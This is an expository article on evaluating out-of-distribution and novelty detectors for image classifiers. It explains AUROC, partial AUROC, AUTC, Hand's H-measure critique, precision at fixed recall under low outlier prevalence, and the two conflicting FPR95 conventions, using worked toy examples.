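# Evaluating Novelty and Out-of-Distribution Detectors: AUROC, Precision at Fixed Recall, and the Construction of Outlier Test Sets

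## Why detection is scored as a trade-off between two errors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Image classifiers need it because they choose every answer from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a common research dataset, contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. A classifier trained on it will give one of those ten labels to any picture, even one of an apple. A detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each input an outlier score, with higher scores for inputs that resemble the training data less. Inputs of the kind the classifier learned from are called ordinary, or in-distribution, and inputs the detector should flag are called outliers.

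What happens after a detector flags an input depends on the application. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) says that a person might examine the input, or the system might carry on under a more conservative fallback policy. The system can also abstain. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier that should reject a user's selfie instead of naming a dish, and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it meets an unfamiliar scene. All of these responses have drawbacks, even if they only take up a reviewer's time or alert the driver needlessly, so a detector that flags everything is no use.

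### The maximum softmax probability

The simplest detector in wide use works directly from the classifier's output and needs no training of its own. It comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which is also the source of the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

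For each class k the classifier computes a number called a logit, ℓₖ. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, and its class is the classifier's prediction. The outlier score is minus this maximum, or one minus it, which ranks inputs in the same order. Using one minus the maximum, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a maximum probability of 0.94 and an outlier score of 0.06. Logits of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 give a maximum of 0.51 and a score of 0.49, so the second input looks more like an outlier.

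A classifier's top probability is a poor estimate of the chance that it is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10 and showed it photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset. The average top probability on the scenes was 72%. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average was 91%. The softmax uses exponentials, which grow fast, so a small difference between logits becomes a large difference between probabilities. The detector relies instead on the order of the scores, since CIFAR-10 photographs mostly get higher top probabilities than the scenes do. In that test the AUROC, which is the probability that a random outlier gets a lower top probability than a random ordinary input, was 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

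The method is still in use. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) includes it among the baselines for detecting new kinds of industrial fault, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, say it is still highly competitive on newer benchmarks. They also think it measures the wrong thing, because a flat set of probabilities means that the classifier cannot tell which known class applies, not that none does. If an airplane happens to have the features that separate dogs from cats, a cat-and-dog classifier will label it "dog" with a probability near one, while an ordinary photograph of an odd-looking cat can get a high outlier score. Both kinds of mistake turn up whenever such a detector is tested, and the evaluation measures count them.

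### What counts as an outlier

Researchers have studied this problem under several names, five of which Yang and colleagues bring together: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, out-of-distribution detection and outlier detection. These differ mostly in their setting. Industrial anomaly detection looks for a scratch on one type of product. Novelty detection treats unfamiliar inputs as something to learn from. Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection usually also require the classifier to keep labelling ordinary inputs correctly. Outlier detection searches a dataset that is fully available from the start, with no separate training set.

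The evaluation hardly changes from one task to the next. Every test item is labeled normal or abnormal, the detector gives it a score, and the evaluator measures how well the scores separate the two groups. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, writes that out-of-distribution and novel-category detection share a goal and metrics and differ only in the source of the outliers (a second dataset in one case, withheld classes of the same dataset in the other). The names have since begun to merge as well. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, found no open-set recognition papers at the top venues that used vision-language models, because open-set benchmarks had become the hard cases of out-of-distribution detection.

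An input can be unlike the training data in two ways. Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows. *OODBench* (2026) defines it by the labels, requiring that the test classes have probability zero in the training data. For example, if a cat-and-dog classifier is shown an airplane, none of its possible answers is correct. Covariate shift is a change in how the input looks while the right label stays the same. Formally, the distribution of images P(x) changes, but the distribution of labels given the image, P(y|x), does not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog.

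Most of the field thinks a detector should not flag the blurry dog. *COOkeD* (2025) states the usual position, that a detector should find semantic shift and treat inputs with only covariate shift as ordinary because the classifier ought to cope with them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag covariate shift too, because it can also make a network's output unreliable. Yang and colleagues favour the usual position but allow exceptions for high-risk work such as classifying medical images, where a model perhaps ought to refuse anything that departs from its training data. This seems right, and it means that evaluators have to choose a rule to suit the application before they compute a score, because the rule determines whether flagging the dog counts as a false alarm or a correct detection.

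Some newer detectors define an outlier by the classes the user names, not by the training data. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was trained on such varied data that hardly any photograph would be foreign to it, so Miyai and colleagues describe a CLIP-based outlier as an image that belongs to none of the named classes. If the user names the ten CIFAR-10 classes, an apple is an outlier, even though CLIP's training data surely contained plenty of apples.

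Outliers also differ in how hard they are to spot. Near outliers closely resemble the known classes, and far outliers plainly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use two near sets, CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes such as bottles and apples, and Tiny ImageNet, another set of small object photographs. Their far outliers are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers, textures and scenes. An earlier version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), separated near from far by type of shift. Its near sets had only semantic shift, and its far sets also had an obvious change of style. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say by meaning which datasets were near, so they sorted them by how badly existing detectors did, and "near" there describes detector performance rather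 than the images themselves.

The distinction greatly affects a detector's score. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a CLIP-based detector with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data reached an AUROC of 91.81% against CIFAR-100 and 100.00% against MNIST. Li and colleagues created a harder case by training a network on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and using the dogs as outliers. That training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and a detector based on distances between the network's internal features got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above guessing.

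### One threshold, two errors

Turning a detector's continuous score into a yes-or-no decision requires a threshold. The detector flags inputs that score at or above the threshold and accepts the rest. It can make two kinds of error. It can accept an outlier, which is a miss, or flag an ordinary input, which is a false alarm.

A small invented example, detector A, makes the arithmetic easy to check. It scores ten ordinary inputs and five outliers:

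- Ordinary inputs: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80
- Outliers: 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector catches four of the five outliers and misses the one at 0.40. It also flags two ordinary inputs, those at 0.60 and 0.80. A confusion table sets out the four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 4 (caught) | 1 (missed) | 5 |
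| Ordinary inputs | 2 (false alarms) | 8 (correctly accepted) | 10 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 15 |

In this table, recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags, 4/5 or 80%. The miss rate is the share of outliers it doesn't flag, 1/5 or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags, 2/10 or 20%. Each of these three rates is calculated from a single row, so doubling the number of ordinary inputs, with the same spread of scores, would not change them. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, 4/6 or 67%. It uses both rows, so it also depends on prevalence, the share of all inputs that are outliers, which is 5/15 or 33% in this test set.

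Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other:

| Threshold | Outliers caught | Miss rate | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 of 5 | 0% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% | 67% |
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 40% | 1 of 10 | 10% | 75% |
| 0.85 | 2 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 10 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold keeps every existing flag and may add new ones, so misses cannot rise and false alarms cannot fall. Raising it has the opposite effect. Some thresholds are clearly worse than others. At 0.60, detector A raises two false alarms, the same number as at 0.50, but misses two outliers, which is more than at 0.50. Among the thresholds that remain after excluding such cases, fewer misses always mean more false alarms. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the ordinary input at 0.80 scores higher than three of the outliers.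 Only a detector whose scores for ordinary inputs and outliers overlap less could reduce both.

At 0.50, detector A happens to have a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 20% each. Dietterich gives a similar figure for a classifier his group built to identify freshwater insects, whose numbers indicate the health of a stream. The classifier covered 54 classes with about 90% accuracy, but the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a field sample also contains small rocks, leaves and trash. A simple estimate in 2011 put the equal error rate for telling new classes from the 54 known ones at 20%, and Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until someone dealt with the new classes.

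The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does, which the scores don't measure. The two errors also differ in practice, as Dietterich points out. To hold false alarms to 5%, a developer can set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on ordinary inputs, without needing any outliers. To catch 95% of outliers, the developer needs the 5th percentile of the outliers' scores, and therefore a sample of inputs that the system has not yet received. Any claim about recall therefore depends on which outliers are in the sample.

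Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a misleading way to rank detectors when outliers are rare. Detector A at a threshold of 0.50 gets 12 of 15 decisions right, an accuracy of 80%. If only 1 input in 100 were an outlier and A's error rates held, its accuracy would still be 80%. A detector that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 99%, even though its recall is zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this reason for not ranking detectors by accuracy. Because any single threshold fixes one particular trade-off between the two errors, they turned to measures that cover every threshold.

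### Which class is positive

Classification textbooks call one of the two classes "positive" and name the rates after it, such as the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Papers on detection disagree about which class that should be. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as positive in their 2018 paper, while Yang and colleagues describe the evaluation with normal inputs as positive. The OpenOOD benchmark switched from normal inputs as positive in its 2022 version to outliers as positive in version 1.5.

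For detector A at 0.50, the switch changes precision from 4/6 to 8/9, since eight of the nine accepted inputs are ordinary. Worse, it changes the meaning of "false positive rate". When outliers are the positive class, this is the false-alarm rate, 2 in 10, and when ordinary inputs are the positive class, it is the miss rate, 1 in 5. The two rates happen to be equal here, so a mix-up could go unnoticed.

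AUROC stays the same when the evaluator switches which class counts as positive and reverses the sign of the scores, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) changes. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR both ways. In one of their tests, a classifier learned 15 newsgroup topics, and five other topics served as outliers. The AUROC was 75%, while the AUPR for the same documents and scores was 92% with the ordinary documents as positive and 45% with the outliers as positive.

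From here on, outliers are the positive class, a higher score means the input is less like the training data, and the detector flags any input whose score is at or above the threshold. Where a published result uses the opposite convention, we state which error it measures.

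## Computing and reading AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's recall against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The curve for detector A starts with the threshold above every score, where the detector flags nothing. The threshold then drops past one input at a time. Each outlier it passes raises recall by 1/5, and each ordinary input raises the false-alarm rate by 1/10.

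| Threshold | Newly flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | outlier | 20% | 0% |
| 0.85 | outlier | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | ordinary | 40% | 10% |
| 0.70 | outlier | 60% | 10% |
| 0.60 | ordinary | 60% | 20% |
| 0.55 | outlier | 80% | 20% |
| 0.45 | ordinary | 80% | 30% |
| 0.40 | outlier | 100% | 30% |
| 0.35 down to 0.05 | seven ordinary | 100% | 40% up to 100% |

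With recall on the vertical axis, the curve climbs in steps from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A perfect detector's curve runs straight up the left side and then along the top.

AUROC is the area under the staircase. Both axes run from 0 to 1, so a perfect detector has an area of 1. Detector A's plot can be divided into ten vertical strips, each 0.1 wide, one for each ordinary input. The first three are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 high and the other seven are 1 high, so the area is 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 7) = 0.88. Because the strips are equally wide, 0.88 is also detector A's average recall when every false-alarm rate counts equally. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) gives this interpretation.

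### Counting pairs

We can get the same AUROC by comparing scores directly, without drawing the curve. Detector A's test set has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of one outlier and one ordinary input. The outlier at 0.40 scores above 7 of the ordinary inputs, the one at 0.55 above 8, the one at 0.70 above 9, and those at 0.85 and 0.90 each score above all 10. The outlier therefore scores higher in 44 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88.

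Dividing the plot into a grid of ten columns and five rows shows why the two calculations agree. Each column belongs to an ordinary input and each row to an outlier, in the order the falling threshold reaches them. Each of the 50 cells represents one pair and has an area of 1/50. A cell lies under the staircase if the curve climbs through its row before crossing its column, which happens exactly when the outlier scores higher than the ordinary input. The area under the staircase is therefore the number of correctly ordered pairs divided by 50.

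Ties count half. If an outlier and an ordinary input have the same score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally through their cell, leaving half of it underneath. If detector A's ordinary input at 0.80 had scored 0.85 instead, it would have tied with an outlier, and the AUROC would have been 43.5/50, or 0.87. In general, for m outliers with scores sᵢ and n ordinary inputs with scores tⱼ,

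AUROC = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1(sᵢ > tⱼ) + ½ · 1(sᵢ = tⱼ)]

where 1(·) is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Statisticians call the double sum the Mann-Whitney U statistic.

The pair interpretation describes a task that a detector rarely has. As Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) point out in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, inputs generally don't arrive in pairs with one known to come from each class. They arrive one at a time, and the detector has to compare each with a threshold. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.88, but it was right for 80% of its test inputs at a threshold of 0.50, because AUROC doesn't measure the share of correct decisions.

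### Chance, and worse than chance

A detector whose scores carry no information has an expected AUROC of 0.5, because outliers and ordinary inputs get scores from the same distribution and either member of a pair is equally likely to score higher. Any threshold flags about the same fraction of outliers as of ordinary inputs, so the curve follows the diagonal. A detector that gives every input the same score gets exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. On small test sets, an uninformative detector's AUROC can be far from 0.5 by chance. With five outliers and ten ordinary inputs, random scores produce AUROCs with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a result of 0.6 would be little evidence that the detector beats chance.

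An AUROC well below 0.5 means that outliers tend to score lower than ordinary inputs. A developer may have used a confidence score as an outlier score, in which case reversing the sign of every score is the right correction and turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. A faulty test set can also produce a value this low. But the detector itself may be at fault if it assigns some outliers lower scores than ordinary inputs, and reversing the scores may then only replace these errors with errors on other inputs.

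Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, trained a one-class support vector machine, a detector that draws a boundary around the training data, on one class of fetal heart-rate recordings and tested it on two other classes as outliers. With one setting, its AUROC was 0.87 on the first outlier class and 0.02 on the second. Reversing the scores would change these values to 0.13 and 0.98. A different setting of the same detector got 0.74 and 0.99, so a developer who had only the first outlier class to test on would have chosen the setting that got 0.02 on the second.

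### What leaves AUROC unchanged

Prevalence does not affect AUROC, provided the kinds of outlier and ordinary input stay the same. If every ordinary input in detector A's test set appeared twice, 88 of 100 pairs would be in the right order, so AUROC would still be 0.88, and the ROC curve would not change. Developers can therefore compare AUROC across test sets with different proportions of outliers. They cannot use it to work out what share of flagged inputs will be outliers, because that share, the precision, depends on prevalence.

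A strictly increasing transformation of the scores doesn't change AUROC either. Doubling every score, squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms leaves every pair in the same order. If the developer applies the same transformation to the threshold, the detector will flag exactly the same inputs.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

A second invented detector, B, gives the ten ordinary inputs the same scores as A but scores the five outliers at 0.22, 0.82, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90. The outlier at 0.22 scores above only 4 ordinary inputs, while the other four score above all 10. B therefore also orders 44 of the 50 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.88.

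The two detectors would nevertheless behave very differently in use. With no false alarms, B catches four of the five outliers and A catches only two. To catch all five, B has to flag 60% of the ordinary inputs and A only 30%. Most of A's errors come from several outliers that score slightly too low, while all of B's come from one outlier that it ranks among the most ordinary inputs. B is much the better detector if its developer can tolerate missing that kind of outlier, but A is better if that kind is dangerous.

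B's ROC curve starts above A's, meets it at a false-alarm rate of 20%, and runs below it from 30% to 60%. Because the curves cross, neither detector is better at every threshold. Hand expects such crossings to be common because researchers tend to compare similar classifiers, often successive versions of one method, whose curves lie close together. He cites a comparison by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) in which only one of ten datasets had a single classifier that was best at all thresholds.

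If two detectors' ROC curves don't cross, the detector with the higher curve has at least as much recall at every false-alarm rate, so AUROC ranks them correctly for any application. If the curves cross, the difference in AUROC is one detector's gains at some false-alarm rates minus its losses at others, and most applications use only a small part of the full range of rates.

### Partial AUROC

One remedy is partial AUROC, which measures the area under only the part of the curve that matters, from a false-alarm rate of 0 up to a chosen limit α. This area is usually divided by α, which gives the average recall over that range, so a perfect detector still scores 1.

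| Largest false-alarm rate, α | Recall at α, A | Recall at α, B | Partial AUROC, A | Partial AUROC, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 100% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The application has to determine the limit, since B looks twice as good as A at 10% and no better at 60%. Random guessing follows the diagonal, so its average recall up to α is α/2, or 0.05 when α is 10%. A partial AUROC of 0.40 at that limit is therefore far better than chance, even though it is below 0.5.

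Škvára and colleagues tested whether selecting detectors by partial AUROC gives better results in practice. They turned 36 public datasets into 172 anomaly-detection problems and ran four standard detectors with a range of settings. They chose the best detector by one measure and calculated how much worse it did on another measure than the best available choice. Detectors selected by AUROC lost an average of 2.4% of the achievable recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while those selected by partial AUROC up to 5% lost 0.9%. When they added anomalies to the training data at a rate of 5%, the losses were 5.2% and 1.1%.

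So partial AUROC was the better guide, but full AUROC was nearly as good when the training data was clean. Full AUROC also ranked the four methods in the same average order as most other measures. The study chose detectors on the test set to isolate the effect of the measure, so a developer who chooses on separate data would also lose performance for other reasons.

Measuring a very low false-alarm rate requires many ordinary inputs. Škvára and colleagues report that antivirus experts want rates of about 1 in 10,000 or less. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a result at that rate would depend on a single image.

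### Separation between scores

AUROC depends only on the rank order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how far apart they are. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, consider this a serious omission. They simulated scores for nine imaginary detectors in three groups, giving every detector in a group the same AUROC (100%, 95.49% or 84.68%).

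The first two detectors both have an AUROC of 100%, but the first leaves a wide gap between the scores of ordinary inputs and outliers, so any threshold in the gap works. The second leaves almost no gap, so a threshold slightly too high or too low causes many errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a detector for real use would want the first, because they must set one threshold before knowing which outliers will arrive. In benchmarks, by contrast, researchers often set a separate threshold for each outlier dataset.

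Their proposed measure, the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), uses plots of the two error rates against the threshold, which runs from 0 to 1. It averages the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR) / 2

With outliers as the positive class, AUFPR is the area under the false-alarm rate and AUFNR is the area under the miss rate. Lower is better. A detector that gives every ordinary input 0 and every outlier 1 gets an AUTC of 0, and one that cannot tell them apart gets 0.5. The nine detectors scored as follows:

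| AUROC | AUTC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.2%, 42.7%, 29.5% |
| 95.49% | 43.2%, 34.5%, 18.8% |
| 84.68% | 32.4%, 31.9%, 41.0% |

AUTC distinguishes detectors that AUROC cannot, but it also makes some odd judgements. The second detector in the top row separates the two groups perfectly, yet all three detectors in the bottom row get a better AUTC. The reason is that, for scores between 0 and 1, the area under the false-alarm curve equals the average score of the ordinary inputs, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average score of the outliers. AUTC therefore depends only on the distance between the two averages:

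AUTC = (1 − (mean outlier score − mean ordinary score)) / 2

Detector A has averages of 0.68 and 0.325 and an AUTC of 0.32. Detector B has an outlier average of 0.734 and an AUTC of 0.30. The lower AUTC slightly favours B, but it does not show that one of B's outliers is nearly impossible to detect.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge several limits of AUTC. It requires scores between 0 and 1, and rescaling those scores changes its value. Halving all of detector A's scores would raise its AUTC from 0.32 to 0.41, even though the detector would flag the same inputs if its threshold were also halved. AUTC also gives both kinds of error equal weight, and it rewards scores near 0 and 1 even when a developer wants the score to be a calibrated probability that the input is an outlier. They recommend reporting the two areas separately, along with the error rates at a fixed threshold, which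 the developer should set without using the final test outliers. They leave open whether wider separation makes a detector more robust.

Their own trial with real detectors gives some reason for doubt. They compared two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. ODIN adjusts a trained classifier's softmax probabilities, and SNGP changes the network so that its output reflects distance from the training data. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had the better (lower) AUTC, 26.4% against 33.6%, and ODIN had the better AUROC, 99.1% against 97.4%. AUROC was the better guide here, because with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, SNGP missed 14.1% of the outliers and ODIN only 4.3%. ODIN did much worse when the outliers were house numbers, with an AUROC of 89.9% and 50.9% of the outliers missed at the same acceptance rate, so its high score on one outlier set was a poor guide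 to its performance on another.

The width of a gap matters only if the scale of the scores is meaningful. A developer who sets the threshold at a percentile of the ordinary scores gets the same decisions on any scale, so the error rates at that percentile are more informative to them than AUTC.

### Hand's objection

Hand's criticism is about cost. Suppose a false alarm costs c, a miss costs 1 − c, and π is the prevalence of outliers. At threshold t, the expected cost per input is

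c(1 − π) · F(t) + (1 − c)π · M(t)

where F is the false-alarm rate and M the miss rate. A developer who knows c can choose the threshold that makes this as small as possible. One who doesn't can average the smallest achievable cost over the values of c that seem likely.

Hand showed that AUROC amounts to an average of this kind. For a smooth, concave ROC curve, the average minimum cost is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) when each value of c is weighted by the share of the detector's scores at the matching threshold. But scores differ between detectors, so AUROC weights the same costs differently for different detectors, even though how bad a miss is should depend on the application. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then judging who is taller by the numbers alone.

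Detectors A and B illustrate the problem. Their curves have dents, so Hand's method first replaces each curve with its convex hull, the line a string would follow if stretched over the top of the staircase. A can go from catching two outliers to catching all five by accepting three more false alarms, one for each extra outlier. B has to accept six more false alarms to catch its last outlier. These ratios determine the implied weights. For A, the weight from 6 of the 15 scores falls on treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For B, no weight falls there, and the weight from 7 of the 15 scores falls on treating a miss as six times as bad as a false alarm. For both detectors, the remaining weight goes to extremes at which one of the two errors doesn't matter.

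Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. The original default weights are highest where the two kinds of error are equally serious and fall to zero where only one of them matters. This can reverse a ranking: in a small dataset of bank customers, the classifier with the lower AUROC (0.567 against 0.591) had the higher H value (0.038 against 0.035). The default weights were a judgement, and in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) Hand and Anagnostopoulos replaced them with weights that are asymmetric when one class is rarer than the other.

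Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) give the main reply in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept Hand's derivation but reject its assumption that the user always finds the best threshold, since the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They assume instead that the user sets the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen input from the data, and that all cost ratios are equally likely. With the costs adjusted for prevalence, the expected loss is then (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4. The weights on costs are the same for every classifier under these assumptions, which removes the inconsistency. They also argue that the H measure is a variation on an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and that the H measure's default weights are no less arbitrary than equal ones. *Visualization of Tradeoff in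 Evaluation* (2015) likewise calls Hand's distributional assumptions arbitrary.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, answered that this interpretation is consistent but seldom useful. It would suit a screening programme that can examine only a certain share of cases and doesn't yet know what share, provided its managers thought they were as likely to examine nearly everyone as hardly anyone. Hand and Anagnostopoulos also derived the original inconsistency from the proportion of correct classifications, without mentioning costs. They added that whether partial AUROC avoids the inconsistency depends on how the user chooses the range and the threshold within it.

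Both sides accept AUROC as a sound measure of ranking, but they disagree about whether it also measures the average loss from decisions. Hand has the stronger case, because few developers set a threshold by drawing an input at random and using its score. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) themselves later advised comparing expected losses under the threshold-setting method that fits the available information.

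In the test set for detectors A and B, a third of the inputs are outliers. B is the better choice there if a miss is less than three times as bad as a false alarm, and A is better above that. If only 1 input in 100 were an outlier, B would be better until a miss was about 150 times as bad. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.88, so comparing their AUROCs does not show this difference.

### When AUROC is the right summary

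AUROC is useful when the ranking of inputs matters, as when a reviewer works through a queue from the most suspicious input down. If the reviewer can check only the first fifty, precision among those fifty matters more. AUROC is also useful early in research, before researchers have decided on an application, a prevalence or a threshold. It lets them compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, and a detector whose ROC curve is higher everywhere also has the higher AUROC.

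Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is more useful than AUROC once a developer knows what rate is tolerable, and partial AUROC is better if only a range is known. The choice matters on real benchmarks such as Fi-ImageNet-1k, an outlier set for ImageNet classifiers, where AUROC and a single-threshold measure lead to different conclusions about difficulty. Publishing the whole ROC curve or the detector's scores would let readers check performance at the false-alarm rates relevant to them.

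## Precision at fixed recall, and how the rarity of outliers changes it

A reviewer who has to open every flagged input needs to know the precision, which AUROC does not give. Precision depends on the threshold, and one way to choose the threshold is to fix the recall:

1. Choose the recall the application needs, such as 95% of outliers.
2. Lower the threshold until the detector catches at least that share of the outliers in the test set.
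3. Report the precision at that threshold, together with the prevalence of outliers in the test set.

To reach a recall of 80%, detector A's threshold must drop to 0.55. It then flags four outliers and two ordinary inputs, so its precision is 4/6, or 67%. Detector B reaches the same recall at a threshold of 0.82 with no false alarms, so its precision is 100%. If the application needs every outlier, A is more precise than B, at 63% (5/8) compared with 45% (5/11). The developer should therefore choose the recall before looking at the results.

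### From prevalence to precision

Suppose a share p of N inputs are outliers, and the detector has recall R and false-alarm rate F. It flags pRN outliers and (1 − p)FN ordinary inputs. Dividing the outliers it flags by everything it flags, N cancels:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The table applies the formula to a detector with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, for 100,000 inputs.

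| Prevalence | Outliers caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer outliers to catch, while the number of false alarms levels off at about 5,000. Low prevalence is common in practice. The MIT lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* give the example of card fraud, which might make up 0.2% of transactions. At that prevalence, this detector's precision would be 3.7%.

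Solving the formula for F gives the false-alarm rate that a target precision P requires:

F = pR(1 − P) / ((1 − p)P)

When 1 input in 100 is an outlier and recall is fixed at 95%, a precision of 50% requires a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.96%, and a precision of 90% requires at most about 0.11%. When 1 input in 1,000 is an outlier, a precision of 50% requires a false-alarm rate of at most 0.095%, which means falsely flagging fewer than ten of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

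### Restating a benchmark's precision

A published precision applies to the mix of inputs in the test set, which usually contains far more outliers than the detector will meet in use. Converting it to another prevalence is easiest with odds, the ratio of outliers to ordinary inputs. The formula above is equivalent to

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [R / F]

Flagging an input therefore multiplies the odds that it is an outlier by R/F. Dividing the odds equivalent to a measured precision by the odds of an outlier in the test set gives R/F, and multiplying R/F by the odds of an outlier in use gives the precision in use, again as odds. Detector A's precision of 67% is equivalent to odds of 2 to 1, and its test set has one outlier for every two ordinary inputs, so R/F is 4. If 1 in 100 inputs is an outlier in use, the odds that a flagged input is an outlier are 4 to 99, which is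 a precision of 3.9%.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one outlier for every five ordinary inputs. They fine-tuned classifiers to spread their probabilities evenly over the classes on a separate collection of outlier images. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, this cut the false-alarm rate at 95% recall from 34.9% to 9.5%, averaged over several outlier sets. If we treat those averages as the rates of a single detector, precision in their test mix rises from 35% to 67%. With 1 outlier in 100 inputs, it rises from 2.7% to 9.2%, so about ten of every eleven flagged images are still ordinary.

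This conversion assumes that only the proportion of outliers changes. If the outliers met in deployment resemble the known classes more closely than those in the test set, recall will fall too. The conversion also fails when a test set is too small to contain any false alarms. Detector B had 100% precision at 80% recall because the test set had only ten ordinary inputs and none scored high enough to be a false alarm, so the conversion would give 100% precision at any prevalence.

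### The two measures called FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, so its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, treats ordinary inputs as positive. Its FPR95 is the fraction of outliers the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition as the ODIN paper.

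The difference can determine which detector looks better. Detectors A and B have too few inputs to measure precision at 95% recall, so the table uses 80% and 90%.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate when the detector catches at least 80% of outliers | 20% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate when it catches at least 90% of outliers | 30% | 60% |
| Miss rate when it accepts 90% of ordinary inputs | 40% | 20% |

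Either of the last two rows could carry the label "FPR90". A is better by one and B by the other.

The two measures also affect precision differently. In one test by Liang and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and cropped Tiny ImageNet images as outliers, ODIN cut the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 5% because they set the threshold to give that rate. With 1 outlier in 100 inputs, precision would rise only from 11.7% to 16.2%. Even a detector that caught every outlier could not exceed 16.8% at that false-alarm rate. Results at a much lower false-alarm rate are therefore more useful to readers who expect outliers to be rare.

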